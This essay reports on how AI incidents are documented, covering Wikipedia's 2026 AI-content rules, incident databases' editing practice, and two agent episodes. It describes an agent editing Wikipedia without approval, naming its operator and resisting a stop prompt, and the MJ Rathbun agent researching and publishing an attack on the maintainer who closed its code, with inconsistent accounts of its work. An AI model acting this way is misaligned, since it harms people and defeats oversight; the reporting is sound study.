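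On 20 March 2026, Wikipedia editors adopted a rule against using a language model "to generate or rewrite article content", as quoted by Gizmodo (2026). Their earlier guideline had only banned using one to write a new article from scratch. Editors may still use a model to suggest improvements to their own prose, if they check the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own, according to Reporters' Lab (2026). They may also use one to help translate articles from other language editions.

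The most drastic of the new measures is Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content. Once editors have established that someone has a history of using AI, they can undo that person's other edits from the same period without reviewing each one. They can also propose deleting any article that the person largely wrote alone. The guideline applies to people whom administrators have blocked or who have mostly stopped editing. Anyone can restore the text, but they must first check every source and take responsibility for the result.

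These rules help keep citations reliable. A reader who follows a citation to a paper that doesn't exist has no way to tell which other sentences are invented, and a volunteer may need an hour to check what a chatbot produced in a minute. But the rules can also remove accurate text. Suppose an editor used a chatbot to write 30 entries about AI failures, and 25 were accurate. Other editors could remove all 30, and the accurate ones would return only if somebody took the time to check them. Since models now write fluent prose, editors using G15 will probably catch careless users far more often than careful ones.

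### The AI agent that wrote about AI safety

The March rule followed an incident in which an AI agent, a program that acts on its own over many steps, wrote Wikipedia articles about AI safety. The fullest account is The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* (2026), a newsletter article named after the agent's username. The agent's operator had built it from Claude, Anthropic's language model, and OpenClaw, software that lets a model act without supervision. In early March the agent created several articles, including one about Long Bets, a project for public wagers on the distant future. According to the agent's own blog, others were about constitutional AI, a way of training a model with a written set of principles, and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on tasks that people find hard to judge.

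A program running on Anthropic's model had written about constitutional AI, a method Anthropic developed. An Anthropic employee paid to do this would have had to disclose it.

Volunteers who check new pages recognised the style and flagged the Long Bets article on 6 March. The agent then admitted it was an AI. One editor posted text intended to make the underlying model stop, and another blocked the account for running a bot without approval. The agent came back to answer questions about its purpose and named its alleged operator, which may have broken Wikipedia's rule against revealing people's identities. It also accused an editor of harassment and incivility, and an administrator then stopped it from posting on its own discussion page.

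*The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026), a blog post of 12 March, called the block fair and stated that the operator had set only a general direction and had not reviewed the edits before they went live. As The Wikipedian pointed out, the post left out the agent's complaint against the editor. It also denied that the editor's text affected the agent, although the first attempt with that text had silenced the agent. The second attempt failed, and an editor who examined the agent's public code found that the operator had apparently changed the code between the two attempts.

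Some editors wondered whether a person was only pretending to be an AI agent. One replied that it made no difference, because editors would have to respond the same way. The incident did little damage to the encyclopedia. Editors turned the Long Bets article into a redirect, and its text survives in web archives. The Wikipedian called the article a competent summary that would pass a casual review but not an expert's. The Wikipedian's author also disclosed using Claude to analyse the long discussion pages, so the best record of the incident was partly prepared with a version of the model involved.

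An agent that works slowly and doesn't identify itself would be harder to catch. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, which had made AI-written edits to various articles, hidden its location and ignored their warnings.

### Dead links and blocked archives

An article that survives deletion debates can still lose its sources to link rot, which happens when publishers move, change or remove the cited web pages. Link rot is a particular danger for Wikipedia's list of deaths linked to chatbots because half of the entries have only one footnote. If 3% of the links stopped working each year, a rate chosen only for illustration, about 13 of the list's 51 links would no longer work after ten years, and three or four deaths would have no working source.

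Readers can sometimes check a claim even when its link is dead. If the footnote gives the author, title, newspaper and date, they may find the article in a library or a news database. This is much less likely if the source was a website that never had a printed edition.

When a source disappears, the usual repair is for an editor to add the address of an archived copy to the footnote. An archive's software saves a dated copy at a new address while the original page is still online. The largest collection is the Wayback Machine, run by the Internet Archive, an American non-profit.

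The repair fails if nobody saved the page in time, and sometimes even if somebody did. 404 Media's story about the banned agent shows visitors two paragraphs and then asks them to sign up, so an archive without an account would save only the opening. A copy saved after the publisher rewrote a story doesn't show what the Wikipedia editor read. After a retraction, an old copy still contains the claims that the publisher has withdrawn. Ars Technica, for example, retracted a story about another AI agent.

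Some publishers now block the Internet Archive, which makes their articles harder to preserve. The Signpost (2026) reported on the blocking and quoted Michael Nelson, a computer scientist who studies web archives. He described the Internet Archive as one of the "good guys", said companies like OpenAI also use its collections, and called it "collateral damage" of the wish to keep news out of language models. The *Guardian* is working with the Internet Archive on a technical compromise. If more publishers block archiving to keep their work from AI companies, their reporting on what those companies' products did will be harder to preserve.

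In February 2026, Wikipedia's editors also decided to stop using archive.today, one of the alternative archives, and to remove every link to it, according to The Signpost's *Single-page Edition* (2026). The site had used its visitors' computers to flood a blog with traffic, and it had altered archived content. The alterations are the worse problem for anyone who relies on a footnote, because an archived copy is useful only if it matches the original, and once the original is gone a reader usually has nothing to compare it with. The editors were right to drop the site, but removing the links left citations without support wherever it held the only copy of a page.

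Legal demands can get both an article and its sources removed. The Wikimedia Foundation normally leaves deletion to volunteers, but very occasionally it deletes an article itself, for example because of a court order. A company or an embarrassed official may find it easier to send a legal demand to the newspaper. If the newspaper withdraws its story and the archive agrees to remove its copy, a sentence about a living person may have no source left, and Wikipedia's rules then require editors to remove it. AI Incident Database editors reduce this risk by storing the text of each report themselves, though they could also receive a legal demand.

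## How a report becomes a record in two community databases

On 9 April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, an elite Wall Street law firm, filed an emergency motion in the US bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings. The motion cited invented legal authorities and misquoted others, and the opposing firm noticed. *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* (Wilbur, 2026) reported that on 18 April the partner Andrew Dietderich apologised in a letter to the judge and attributed some of the errors to AI. Dietderich attached a list of the mistakes and said the firm had rechecked its other filings in the case and found no more AI errors, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*.

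Atherton and McGregor use this motion as an example several times in Version 2 of their guide for AI Incident Database (AIID) editors, published in October 2026. The AIID also has a record of the motion, *Incident 1558*, so readers can compare the guide's rules with what an editor did.

### Submitting a source

The AIID's submission form has fields for a source's address, title, author, date and full text. Software can fetch the text, but the submitter should check it against the original. If the database already covers the event, the submitter enters the existing record's number, and the source becomes another report in that record. Otherwise the submitter leaves the number blank, and an editor decides whether to create a record. A second newspaper story, a lawsuit or a regulator's inquiry about the same event should not produce a second incident record.

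When editors store a source's text, they may remove menus, advertisements and cookie notices, but they must not paraphrase or tidy the wording. If a badly formatted page needs heavy changes, they should keep the original file so another editor can check the result.

A new record needs a first source that establishes what happened. Atherton and McGregor give an order of preference:

1. A public document that directly establishes the event, such as a court filing, a recall notice or a company's disclosure.
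2. An independent report with clear sourcing and a stable address.
3. A specialist or local source with facts that nobody else has published.
4. A first-hand social media post, if it is the only direct evidence and editors can preserve or corroborate it.

Between sources of similar quality, editors should take the earliest one without a paywall.

By this order, Dietderich's letter should come first, but in August 2026 the three reports attached to Incident 1558 were news stories from Reuters, the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*. Daniel Atherton, who edited the record, had put a link to the letter in the editor's notes, which the guide allows. The AIID stores the text of attached reports but not of pages that an editor only links to, so the best evidence for the event is the part of the record most likely to be lost if a web page moves or disappears.

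The last category on the list includes sources that Wikipedia's editors would usually reject. For example, the AI Incident Database's *Report 7027* (2026) is a developer's own newsletter post about losing a live database. It supports a record about a coding agent that reportedly deleted the database and its backups.

### The five-question test

An editor then uses the guide's five questions to decide whether the source describes an incident, and the motion passes all five.

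| Question | Answer for the motion |
|---|---|
| Is there a specific event? | Yes: one filing, in one case, on a known date |
| Can the editor identify an AI system? | Yes, in general terms: the firm admitted using AI, though the record does not name the tool |
| Did the AI help cause the harm? | Yes for the AI's inventions, though Dietderich did not blame AI for every error |
| Was there harm, or a credible near harm? | Yes: the court and the opposing firm had to deal with false authorities |
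| Is the evidence adequate? | Yes: the firm's own admission and several news reports |

To decide whether an AI system caused a harm, editors use a but-for test. They ask whether that specific harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the system. The AI need not be the only cause or the main one, and passing the test doesn't mean that the system malfunctioned or that its developer broke the law.

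Khoa Lam, then the AIID's senior editor, described an example in *Editor's Story* (Atherton, Lam and colleagues, 2023). A New York detective reportedly had footage of a suspect that was too blurred for a facial recognition search. He thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so he searched with a picture of Harrelson instead, and the search led to an arrest. The software may have worked as designed, but the event still counts as an incident because the arrest would probably not have happened in that way without the software.

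The same test excludes some stories that look like AI failures. For example, if a company collects employees' data to train an AI system and ordinary but misconfigured access controls expose the data, the leak is outside the AIID's scope because AI was only the reason for collecting the data.

The threshold for harm is fairly low, and a court filing that someone later corrects can meet it. Inconvenience alone does not, so editors leave out a chatbot outage that annoys thousands of people unless it has a more serious effect, such as interrupting emergency care. An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects the problem and shuts itself down usually doesn't.

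AIID editors count invented citations as an incident only when they enter a consequential legal process. If a colleague at Sullivan & Cromwell had caught the firm's invented citations on 8 April, editors would have left them out as an error in a private draft. This limit is sensible for a database of harm, but it means readers can't use the AIID to learn how often lawyers catch such errors in time, which they would need to know to judge how risky the tools are.

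### Incidents, issues and variants

The AIID's editors added a separate category for issues after building up a backlog of reports that described a danger but no harmful event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives some examples. One report was about a Chinese AI "prosecutor" that could supposedly press charges with 97% accuracy. It was not an incident because nobody had yet come to harm. Another was about small changes to street signs that could fool image-recognition software, a weakness that no attacker had yet exploited.

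They also expected generative AI to cause far more incidents than editors could write up one by one, so they introduced the variant, a separate event that involves the same AI system as a known incident and has similar causes and harms. Editors can group a variant under the earlier incident even if it has no published report of its own. At the end of 2022 the AIID had slightly more than 400 incidents. From then until spring 2026 it grew by about 26 a month, much more slowly than the founders had predicted, probably in part because so few people were editing it.

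The number of incidents depends partly on how editors choose to apply the variant rule. If they applied it strictly, a thousand lawyers who each filed citations invented by ChatGPT could appear as one incident with 999 variants. But editors gave at least eight other cases of faulty citations or quotations in legal documents their own numbers in the same three-month batch as Incident 1558. The guide permits separate numbers where grouping would hide different people, places or consequences. It also advises against calling an event a variant if the AI system is unknown, as it is for the Sullivan & Cromwell motion.

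Editors may also create one record for a whole disinformation campaign and another for a single video within it, if the video has its own date, target or consequences. A researcher who adds up the records would then count that video twice.

### Date, title, description and tags

Editors use the date of the harmful event, or the date when harm first occurred if the episode was long. If they can't establish either, they use the date of a lawsuit or investigation or, failing that, of the first public report. Incident 1558 is dated 9 April, the date of the filing. The OECD's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes for AI-Generated Errors in Court Filing* (2026), an entry in its monitor AIM, is dated 21 April, when the news broke.

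The twelve-day gap hardly matters here, but gaps can be much longer. In mid-2026, AIID editors added a record of a wrongful arrest in Maryland and dated it June 2021. The counts for past years in a chart of incidents by date will therefore keep changing. The record of the motion, Incident 1558, was also slow to appear. Incident 1549 concerns an event of 17 June, so if editors number records in order, they created Incident 1558 more than two months after the firm filed the motion.

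The title and description have to separate what someone alleges from what a source has established:

- For a claim in a news report or a pending lawsuit, editors write "reportedly" or "allegedly".
- If a company admits an event, they state that event as fact and stay cautious about anything it still disputes.
- If a court or regulator formally finds a violation, they state the finding.
- If the parties settle and nobody admits wrongdoing, they go on calling the wrongdoing alleged.

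This wording is the main way in which editors remind readers that they record allegations and do not judge them.

Atherton did not fully follow these rules for the motion. In August 2026 the title was "Sullivan & Cromwell Reportedly Filed Emergency Bankruptcy Motion Containing AI-Generated Legal Errors". The firm had admitted filing the motion, so "reportedly" casts doubt on something nobody disputes. The guide's example title drops the word and adds the name of the case. The guide is newer than the title, so the editors may have improved their practice.

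Descriptions should be about 500 characters and make sense to a "cold reader", someone who has not seen the news. Atherton's is about 420 characters. He explained that Sullivan & Cromwell had acknowledged AI hallucinations (false material that a model makes up) and had not followed its own policies on AI and citation checking. But he didn't say that Sullivan & Cromwell is a law firm or explain what its "formal remedial response" involved.

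Tags identify who developed the AI system, who used it, whom it harmed and what kind of system it was. Each named organisation should also have a general tag, so researchers can find similar cases. Since the record doesn't include the tool's name, Atherton entered the developer as "Generative AI developers". Under the guide, editors should not guess a developer from a law firm's client list or a product's popularity.

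Two of his other choices are questionable. He tagged both the firm and Dietderich himself as having deployed the AI. Dietderich wrote the apology, but that is not evidence that he used the tool, and the notes do not explain the tag. Atherton also tagged the bankruptcy court as harmed but left out the general tag "Courts", which the guide now pairs with it. As a result, a search for all incidents that harmed courts would have missed one of the best-known examples.

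Editors are supposed to leave out the names of private victims when the names add nothing. But a few months before Version 2 of the guide came out, they put a Somerset man's full name in the title of Incident 1509, about a scam in which he reportedly lost £140,000. He may have chosen to speak publicly, but readers can't tell that from the title alone.

Software then adds links to "similar incidents", which it picks by comparing the wording. For the Sullivan & Cromwell motion, it linked to records of a fatal Tesla crash and of hate speech against the Rohingya on Facebook. Readers can click a button to flag bad matches.

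### Who does the work

Of the 5,866 submissions that Mengesha and colleagues counted, 4,932 came from named contributors and 934 from anonymous ones. Atherton submitted so many that the other 122 named contributors averaged only about 13 each. Most contributors told the AIID that they submit articles they happen to read. Some also set up keyword alerts, or use language models and Google Translate to find stories in other languages.

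The AI Incident Database's *About* page also credits Atherton with 902 new incidents, more than half of the total. In July 2026 that page named only two incident editors, Atherton and Sean McGregor. At least four people were editing in 2023, two of them volunteers. When one person finds most of the sources and also edits records, a colleague is less likely to notice a weak source or a doubtful tag.

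Atherton said the hardest part of the work was establishing the order of events, who had deployed the system and exactly who had been harmed. Another editor, Janet Schwartz, said she had most trouble with articles that cover one part of a bigger story, because she had to find other articles to learn the original date and cause. Lam found it hardest to decide whether something was an incident at all.

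The guide warns editors about five biases. Automation bias means trusting fetched text, an AI summary or a suggested tag without opening the source. Confirmation bias means accepting a weak allegation because it fits what the editor already thinks of a company. Cultural bias means judging privacy or dignity by one country's standards, and availability bias means recording mostly English-language stories that are easy to find. Hindsight bias makes a risk look obvious after a recall or a verdict.

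Automation bias is a practical concern for AIID editors because they use AI themselves. Atherton and McGregor disclose that they used generative AI tools to help research and draft the guide. Their example of a web address that needs cleaning up contains a tag showing that the link came from ChatGPT. Editors must open every source that an AI tool suggests and check its quotations and dates, as someone at Sullivan & Cromwell should have done with the motion.

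Efforts to correct availability bias can themselves distort the totals. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that he noticed reports of AI-generated videos around the country's election, then searched local news for earlier cases. The records preserve cases that the international press had mostly ignored, but a researcher who didn't know about the search could easily conclude that deepfakes had suddenly surged in Kosovo.

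The way editors divided the cases also raised the number of records. One record covers AI-generated airport videos in which emigrants supported the politician Albin Kurti, and another covers similar videos in which they opposed him. Separate records are defensible because the messages were opposed and different people may have made the videos, but an editor in a hurry might have combined them into one.

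In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) concedes that after eight years, companies and governments have not built their own incident databases and shared the data as he had hoped. Companies understand their own failures best, but a frank written account of harm could become evidence against them in court. The AIID's editors therefore usually have to wait until a failure becomes public, as this one did after an opponent checked the citations.

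### Unclear causes, severity and boundaries

The motion is easy to record because it involves a single document, a known date and an admission. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Atherton, McGregor and three co-authors, explains why many events are harder to fit into a record. Its main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many families fell into severe financial difficulty, many children went into foster care, and the government resigned.

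It is unclear when the authorities introduced the faulty parts of the algorithm, so the incident has no obvious start. It has no obvious end either, since a child's years in foster care can do damage long after the accusation. The AIID has one record for the whole scandal, but editors could have treated the harm to each family as a separate incident, which would have added thousands to the count.

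Some harm is spread so thinly that no individual victim stands out. Incident 348 concerns a claim that YouTube's recommendation software showed election-fraud videos disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. It is hard to tell whether any one viewer was harmed, but the effect on public debate could be serious. According to a 2024 paper, the AIID records such cases as incidents. Under version 2 of the guide, which is stricter, editors should file a study that finds only a general pattern as an issue, so a claim like the one about YouTube might now not count as an incident.

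Some missing facts about cause and severity are known to someone but unavailable to editors, such as the name of a tool that a law firm hasn't disclosed. Others are unattainable because a company never kept the logs or somebody destroyed them, and no reporting law could recover those. The but-for test has a deeper problem, since it depends on what would have happened without the AI, which nobody can observe. The answer is fairly clear for the motion, because a lawyer working without AI would be unlikely to invent a case by accident, but it is much less clear for a suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot.

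Separate teams have tried to fix this by adding their own labels to AIID records. In one scheme, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, annotators mark each technical cause as known or only potential, quote the passage they relied on and give their reasons. By 2024 they had labeled 188 incidents, about a quarter of the database at the time.

Another scheme, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, which usually can't be observed directly. Its developers rewrote their definitions and examples several times to make annotators agree more often. Some disagreement remained, partly because people from different backgrounds see harm differently, which is a good reason to be wary of precise-looking statistics about the severity of AI incidents.

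### What can change after publication

Editors can attach later developments, such as a fine, a recall or an apology, to an existing record. They should rewrite the description only if new information changes the central facts, and they should explain any change to what the record covers. Each record page links to its history.

Later reporting sometimes removes the basis for a record. A forensic report may turn out to be a forgery, or experts may decide that a supposed deepfake is a real video. Editors should then pause work on a new submission or revise the published record to note the doubt. If nothing supports the claim that AI was involved, they may reclassify the record or remove it from the incident collection. A researcher who downloaded the database before the correction will still have the old version.

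A company's incident total can change without any new event. AIID editors tag incidents from a shared list of people, organisations and systems, and different spellings create duplicate entries. If "Sullivan & Cromwell" had two incidents and "Sullivan & Cromwell LLP" had three different ones, merging the entries would leave one with five incidents.

Editors can't undo a merge through the normal interface. The software moves every reference from one entry to the other, deletes the emptied entry and leaves a redirect in its place. It also suggests possible duplicates by comparing names, which can mislead editors because a parent company and its subsidiary often have similar names. If an editor merges the two by mistake, the parent takes on all the subsidiary's incidents. Repairing this may require restoring data from the underlying database, and Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to improvise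 a fix.

The criteria change too. Editors apply Version 2 to new records and to old ones they are revising, but they don't have to update every other old record to match. Two similar events from 2021 and 2026 may therefore have different tags, or one may be classified as an incident and the other as an issue.

For these reasons, Atherton and McGregor advise researchers to note the date of the copy they used and to cite the original reports as well as the incident page. They also warn against several common inferences:

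- A company with more incidents is not necessarily less safe. A fair comparison needs a measure of exposure, such as miles driven or conversations held.
- A country or industry with no incidents may still have plenty of harm that nobody reported.
- A product can keep its name while the technology changes, so a system from 2022 may have little in common with its 2026 namesake.
- Two organisations that appear together on a page may have no relationship beyond the incident.

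The motion shows why the last warning is needed. Atherton tagged the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, apparently Sullivan & Cromwell's opponent in the case, as a harmed party. The site's software lists organisations from the same incident as "related entities", so two firms on opposite sides of a dispute can look like associates. Boies Schiller also appears in Incident 1555, because its own brief allegedly cited a nonexistent case. Its incident total would therefore combine an incident in which it was a victim with one in which it was allegedly at fault.

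### How the AIAAIC Repository differs

The AIAAIC Repository covers incidents and controversies "driven by and relating to" AI, algorithms and automation. An AIID editor has to decide whether a simple name-matching program counts as AI, but an AIAAIC reviewer can accept it as an algorithm. The words "relating to" also seem to require a weaker connection to AI than the AIID's but-for test does. A leak of employee data from a badly secured AI project would be outside the AIID's scope but plausibly within the AIAAIC's.

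*Why We Need to Know More* (Turri and Dzombak, 2023) compared the two databases. At the time, the AIID had fields for the start and end dates of an event, while the AIAAIC Repository gave only the year. A researcher using the repository therefore couldn't tell whether an incident came before or after a product update or a new law from the same year. The repository also had a field for the operator of a system, while the AIID separated the developer from other responsible parties.

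Readers can filter AIAAIC's spreadsheet by location, industry, technology and "transparency type", according to beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*. The transparency category is useful for studying companies.

In the 2024 copy of its spreadsheet, AIAAIC let anyone copy, adapt and redistribute the data under its terms. It reserved for premium members its data on impacts and its collections on particular topics, which researchers would want when studying who was harmed and how badly. The AIID offers its complete database as a free download.

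AIAAIC also used the sheet to invite questions, suggestions and complaints. The sheet linked to a separate page on how the repository is managed, but did not itself specify when a complaint would lead AIAAIC to correct or remove an entry. It therefore gave companies and people who object to an entry less guidance than the AIID's published rules on reversed reporting do.

The two sets of criteria treat the story of the Chinese AI prosecutor differently. McGregor and colleagues rejected it as an incident because the system had not yet harmed any defendant, and filed such stories under issues. Under AIAAIC's scope, a public dispute about the same system could qualify as a controversy before it was used to charge anyone. AIAAIC's total can therefore rise because people are arguing more about AI, even if AI does no more harm than before.

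## An AI agent's attack on a software maintainer, as recorded on his blog

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh after he turned down its code. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. He described the attack in four posts on his website, The Shamblog, beginning with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026). Reporters, other bloggers and an AI Incident Database (AIID) editor all drew on these posts, so much of the public record comes from the victim.

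### From a declined change to a personal attack

Matplotlib's volunteers work on GitHub, a site where anyone can propose a change to shared code by opening a pull request, which a maintainer then accepts or closes. Shambaugh had written up a possible small speed improvement, and the project had reserved it for new programmers to practice on. Matplotlib's policy also required a human who understood the code to be involved in any new contribution.

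The agent ran on OpenClaw, software also used by the agent that wrote Wikipedia articles a month later. In *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), a post dated 10 February on its own blog, it described replacing all 52 uses of one function across 20 files. Matplotlib's automatic tests failed almost at once, because the replacement doesn't work on data of mixed shapes. The agent cut the change back to nine replacements in four files, and the tests passed. In a post dated the next day, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), it described three replacements in three files and a 36% speed-up, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. The agent may have revised the code in between, but it didn't explain the difference in either post.

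Shambaugh closed the request, noting that the agent's website identified it as an AI and that the task was meant for human contributors. About half an hour later the agent replied with a link to a blog post titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story" and added, "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." The blogger DeepakNess copied both comments. The web address in that copy is missing its ".html" ending. The agent wrote in *Two Hours of War* that it had deleted its first comment because the address was wrong, then reposted it, so DeepakNess probably preserved the deleted comment.

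The attack was about 1,100 words long. The agent accused Shambaugh of discrimination, ego and fear of competition, and called him a hypocrite because Matplotlib had accepted a 25% speed-up from him. According to Shambaugh, it also searched the web for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact. *Two Hours of War* records how the agent carried out the attack. Under the heading "Counterattack", it lists the steps of writing a "scathing" post, publishing it and linking to it from the closed request. Under the label "Research the target", it gives the commands the agent had used to look up Shambaugh's past work. The agent later posted an apology but left the attack online.

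The agent and Shambaugh gave the same reason for the closure, so that part of the account is reliable. Shambaugh later added that the maintainers had discussed the idea further and would not have accepted the code from anyone, because the gain was too fragile and depended too much on which machine ran the code. One of his readers objected that a human beginner would then have wasted the same effort. The closing comment survives word for word, so readers can see that Shambaugh closed the request because of who had sent it and that the technical objection came later.

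### What Shambaugh published

Shambaugh spent hours writing his first post on the day of the attack. By 12 February the programmer Simon Willison was recommending it on his own site. Shambaugh could work quickly because he had been following OpenClaw's spread and had tried a similar coding agent at home. He understood that a program had written the attack, not an obsessive stranger who might hurt him.

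His next posts contain evidence that a reporter on a deadline would have been unlikely to collect:

- Activity data. Shambaugh asked readers for help in working out how the agent operated, and Robert Lehmann sent a spreadsheet showing how to extract its actions from GitHub. In his third post, subtitled *Forensics and More Fallout*, Shambaugh offered a fuller version as a download. The agent had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours in.
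- The agent's settings. OpenClaw agents have a text file called SOUL.md that describes their personality, and they can rewrite it themselves. Shambaugh reproduced the whole file in his fourth post, subtitled *The Operator Came Forward*. The agent had published a copy too, but without the last several lines.
- The operator's statement. The person running the agent contacted Shambaugh anonymously, and Shambaugh quoted the explanation at length.
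- A false quotation. In his second post, *More Things Have Happened*, Shambaugh copied a passage that the news site Ars Technica had wrongly attributed to him and linked to an archived copy of the article.

Shambaugh's blog quotes the operator at length, so readers can judge an apparent slip for themselves. The operator denied having ordered the attack or read it in advance, but between those two denials wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". Taken literally, this is a confession, but the surrounding sentences suggest that the operator left out the word "not", and Shambaugh read it that way. A reporter who paraphrased the statement would probably have corrected the slip without mentioning it.

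Shambaugh also withheld clues he had found about the operator's location and background because he didn't want to start a witch hunt. He was probably right to do so, but it means nobody else can check them.

### How far a person directed the agent

The operator called the project a social experiment. The agent was supposed to find and fix bugs in scientific software, write about its work and handle replies without help. When the agent reported a comment on GitHub, the operator usually told it to respond by itself. After the agent posted its attack and reported the angry reaction, the operator's only advice was to "act more professional".

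The SOUL.md file describes the agent as a "scientific programming God". It includes instructions to champion free speech, not to "stand down" when right, and not to be an asshole, but no instruction to attack anyone. Shambaugh found it remarkable how ordinary the file was, since people usually have to trick a model with elaborate instructions to make it misbehave.

He set out three explanations and gave his odds for each.

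| Explanation | Odds | Some of the evidence he gave for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval | 75% | Long posts written too fast for a person; the operator's denial; an apology and no further attacks |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could message the agent at any time, and may have invented the SOUL.md file |
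| A person wrote it while posing as an AI | 5% | No earlier attack of this kind; a study estimating that people were behind 54% of activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents |

Shambaugh based these odds on his own judgement rather than a calculation. The 59 hours of activity make it very unlikely that a person did all the typing, but they are weak evidence about whether the operator directed the attack, because the operator could have ordered it in one short message. Shambaugh conceded in his third post that the data did not settle this question.

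Even if the agent acted alone, it isn't clear who made it so combative. Some lines in SOUL.md contain human-looking spelling mistakes, such as "Your a scientific programming God!", while others resemble AI writing. The operator did not know when the lines about standing firm and free speech were added to the file. The agent's account doesn't settle the question, because in one comment it described guidance from its operator and also described itself as the operator.

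The file's edit history and the operator's messages could settle much of this, but Shambaugh had neither. The operator then deleted the machine the agent ran on, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). The agent had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company would have a full log.

Shambaugh's summary of the event, which he repeated above each later post, states without qualification that the agent "autonomously wrote and published" the attack. The summary also appears above the post in which he put the chance of that at 75%, so readers who stop there will come away more certain than he was.

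### The Ars Technica retraction

On Friday 13 February Ars Technica, an established technology news site owned by Condé Nast, published an article by Benj Edwards and Kyle Orland about the attack. It included several quotations, attributed to Shambaugh's blog, that he had not written. Nobody at Ars Technica had contacted him. One quotation, which he copied into his second post, was a warning that false content could become "part of a persistent public record". Another, about the blurring line between human intent and machine output, survives in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

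In a note on 15 February, Ken Fisher, the editor-in-chief, admitted that the article contained "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool", called this a serious failure and apologised to Shambaugh. The site's policy banned AI-generated material unless writers labelled it and used it for demonstration. Fisher said the staff had reviewed recent work and found no other cases.

Edwards took responsibility on Bluesky. He said he had been ill and in a hurry, and had accidentally used ChatGPT's paraphrase of the blog in place of Shambaugh's own words. He said he and Orland had written the article's text themselves. Ars Technica later dismissed him, as Futurism's *Drawing Lines* first reported.

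The article was online for less than two hours. According to Ars Technica's retraction notice, quoted in MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry*, it was published at 2:40 pm and removed at 4:22 pm the same day. 404 Media's reporter also dated the removal to that Friday, and a reader of Shambaugh's blog copied in a forum message from that afternoon in which an Ars Technica staff member confirmed that the story was gone. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* dates the removal two days later, probably because its writer confused the removal with Fisher's note.

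When 404 Media's reporter tried the article's address on Sunday, it led to an error page. Ars Technica also published a retraction notice under the original headline, stating only that the story "did not meet our standards". Shambaugh asked the editors to restore the full text and give the specific reason for the retraction. He said readers might otherwise conclude, as some already had, that the attack never happened. Aftermath's *Story About AI Being Mean Gets Pulled* similarly objected that news sites normally correct a faulty story instead of deleting it.

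Both were right about this. Fisher's note explains what went wrong, but a reader who finds only the retraction notice can't tell whether just the quotations were false or the whole story was. Readers can still see what the article contained in the archived copy that Shambaugh and Aftermath both linked to. But that copy predates the retraction, so someone who finds it without Shambaugh's post or Fisher's note could quote the invented remarks again.

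The episode is a difficult case for any rule that ranks news sites above personal blogs. Wikipedia's limits on self-published sources would lead an editor to prefer the Ars Technica article to Shambaugh's blog, but the article misreported what he had written, which the blog recorded correctly. But Ars Technica had editors who could withdraw the article within hours, and readers who held them to account with more than 1,300 comments on their statement. Shambaugh described this as an example of the system working.

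### How the incident databases recorded the dispute

Editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) split the story into two records. *Incident 1373* covers the agent's attack and has six reports: four posts by Shambaugh, a news story from The Register, and Ars Technica's retraction notice. That count overstates how many people looked into the event, because one witness wrote four of the reports and the retraction notice contains nothing about the attack beyond its headline.

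Daniel Atherton, who edited the record, wrote that the agent attacked Shambaugh after "his GitHub pull request was closed", but the request was the agent's and Shambaugh closed it. Atherton also wrote that nobody had identified the operator. That is true of the operator's name, but he left out the operator's statement, even though the post quoting it is attached to the record. He also listed Matplotlib, a charting library, and GitHub, a website for sharing code, among the AI systems allegedly implicated, although neither is an AI system. A researcher counting incidents by AI system would have to remove both by hand.

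The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1392* covers the false quotations. The database's *Ars Technica* page, which lists the publication's incidents, included it by 2 March, 17 days after the article appeared. The record then had two reports and the word "reportedly" in its title. It now has five reports, including Fisher's note and a newsroom AI policy that Ars Technica published later. Atherton has also dropped "reportedly", which improved the title because Ars Technica had announced the retraction.

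The OECD's monitor, AIM, has an entry dated 3 March, *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026). Its date and headline come from the reporter's dismissal, so anyone who used it to date the harm would be off by more than two weeks. The entry covers the tools involved more completely than the AIID's record. It mentions both ChatGPT and an experimental tool based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while Atherton tagged only ChatGPT and its developer, OpenAI. A count of incidents by company would therefore depend on which record the researcher used.

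### Blogs that repeat the story and blogs that add to it

Many of the pages about the dispute contain no new evidence. *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026), posted on 19 February on the security expert Bruce Schneier's widely read blog, consists of the word "Interesting", Shambaugh's summary, and links to Shambaugh's second post and a *Wall Street Journal* article. The post is useful for finding the originals, but the summary states as fact that the agent acted autonomously, and Schneier's reputation may lead readers to think he had checked this. The first commenter objected that nobody could know it without seeing the agent's instructions.

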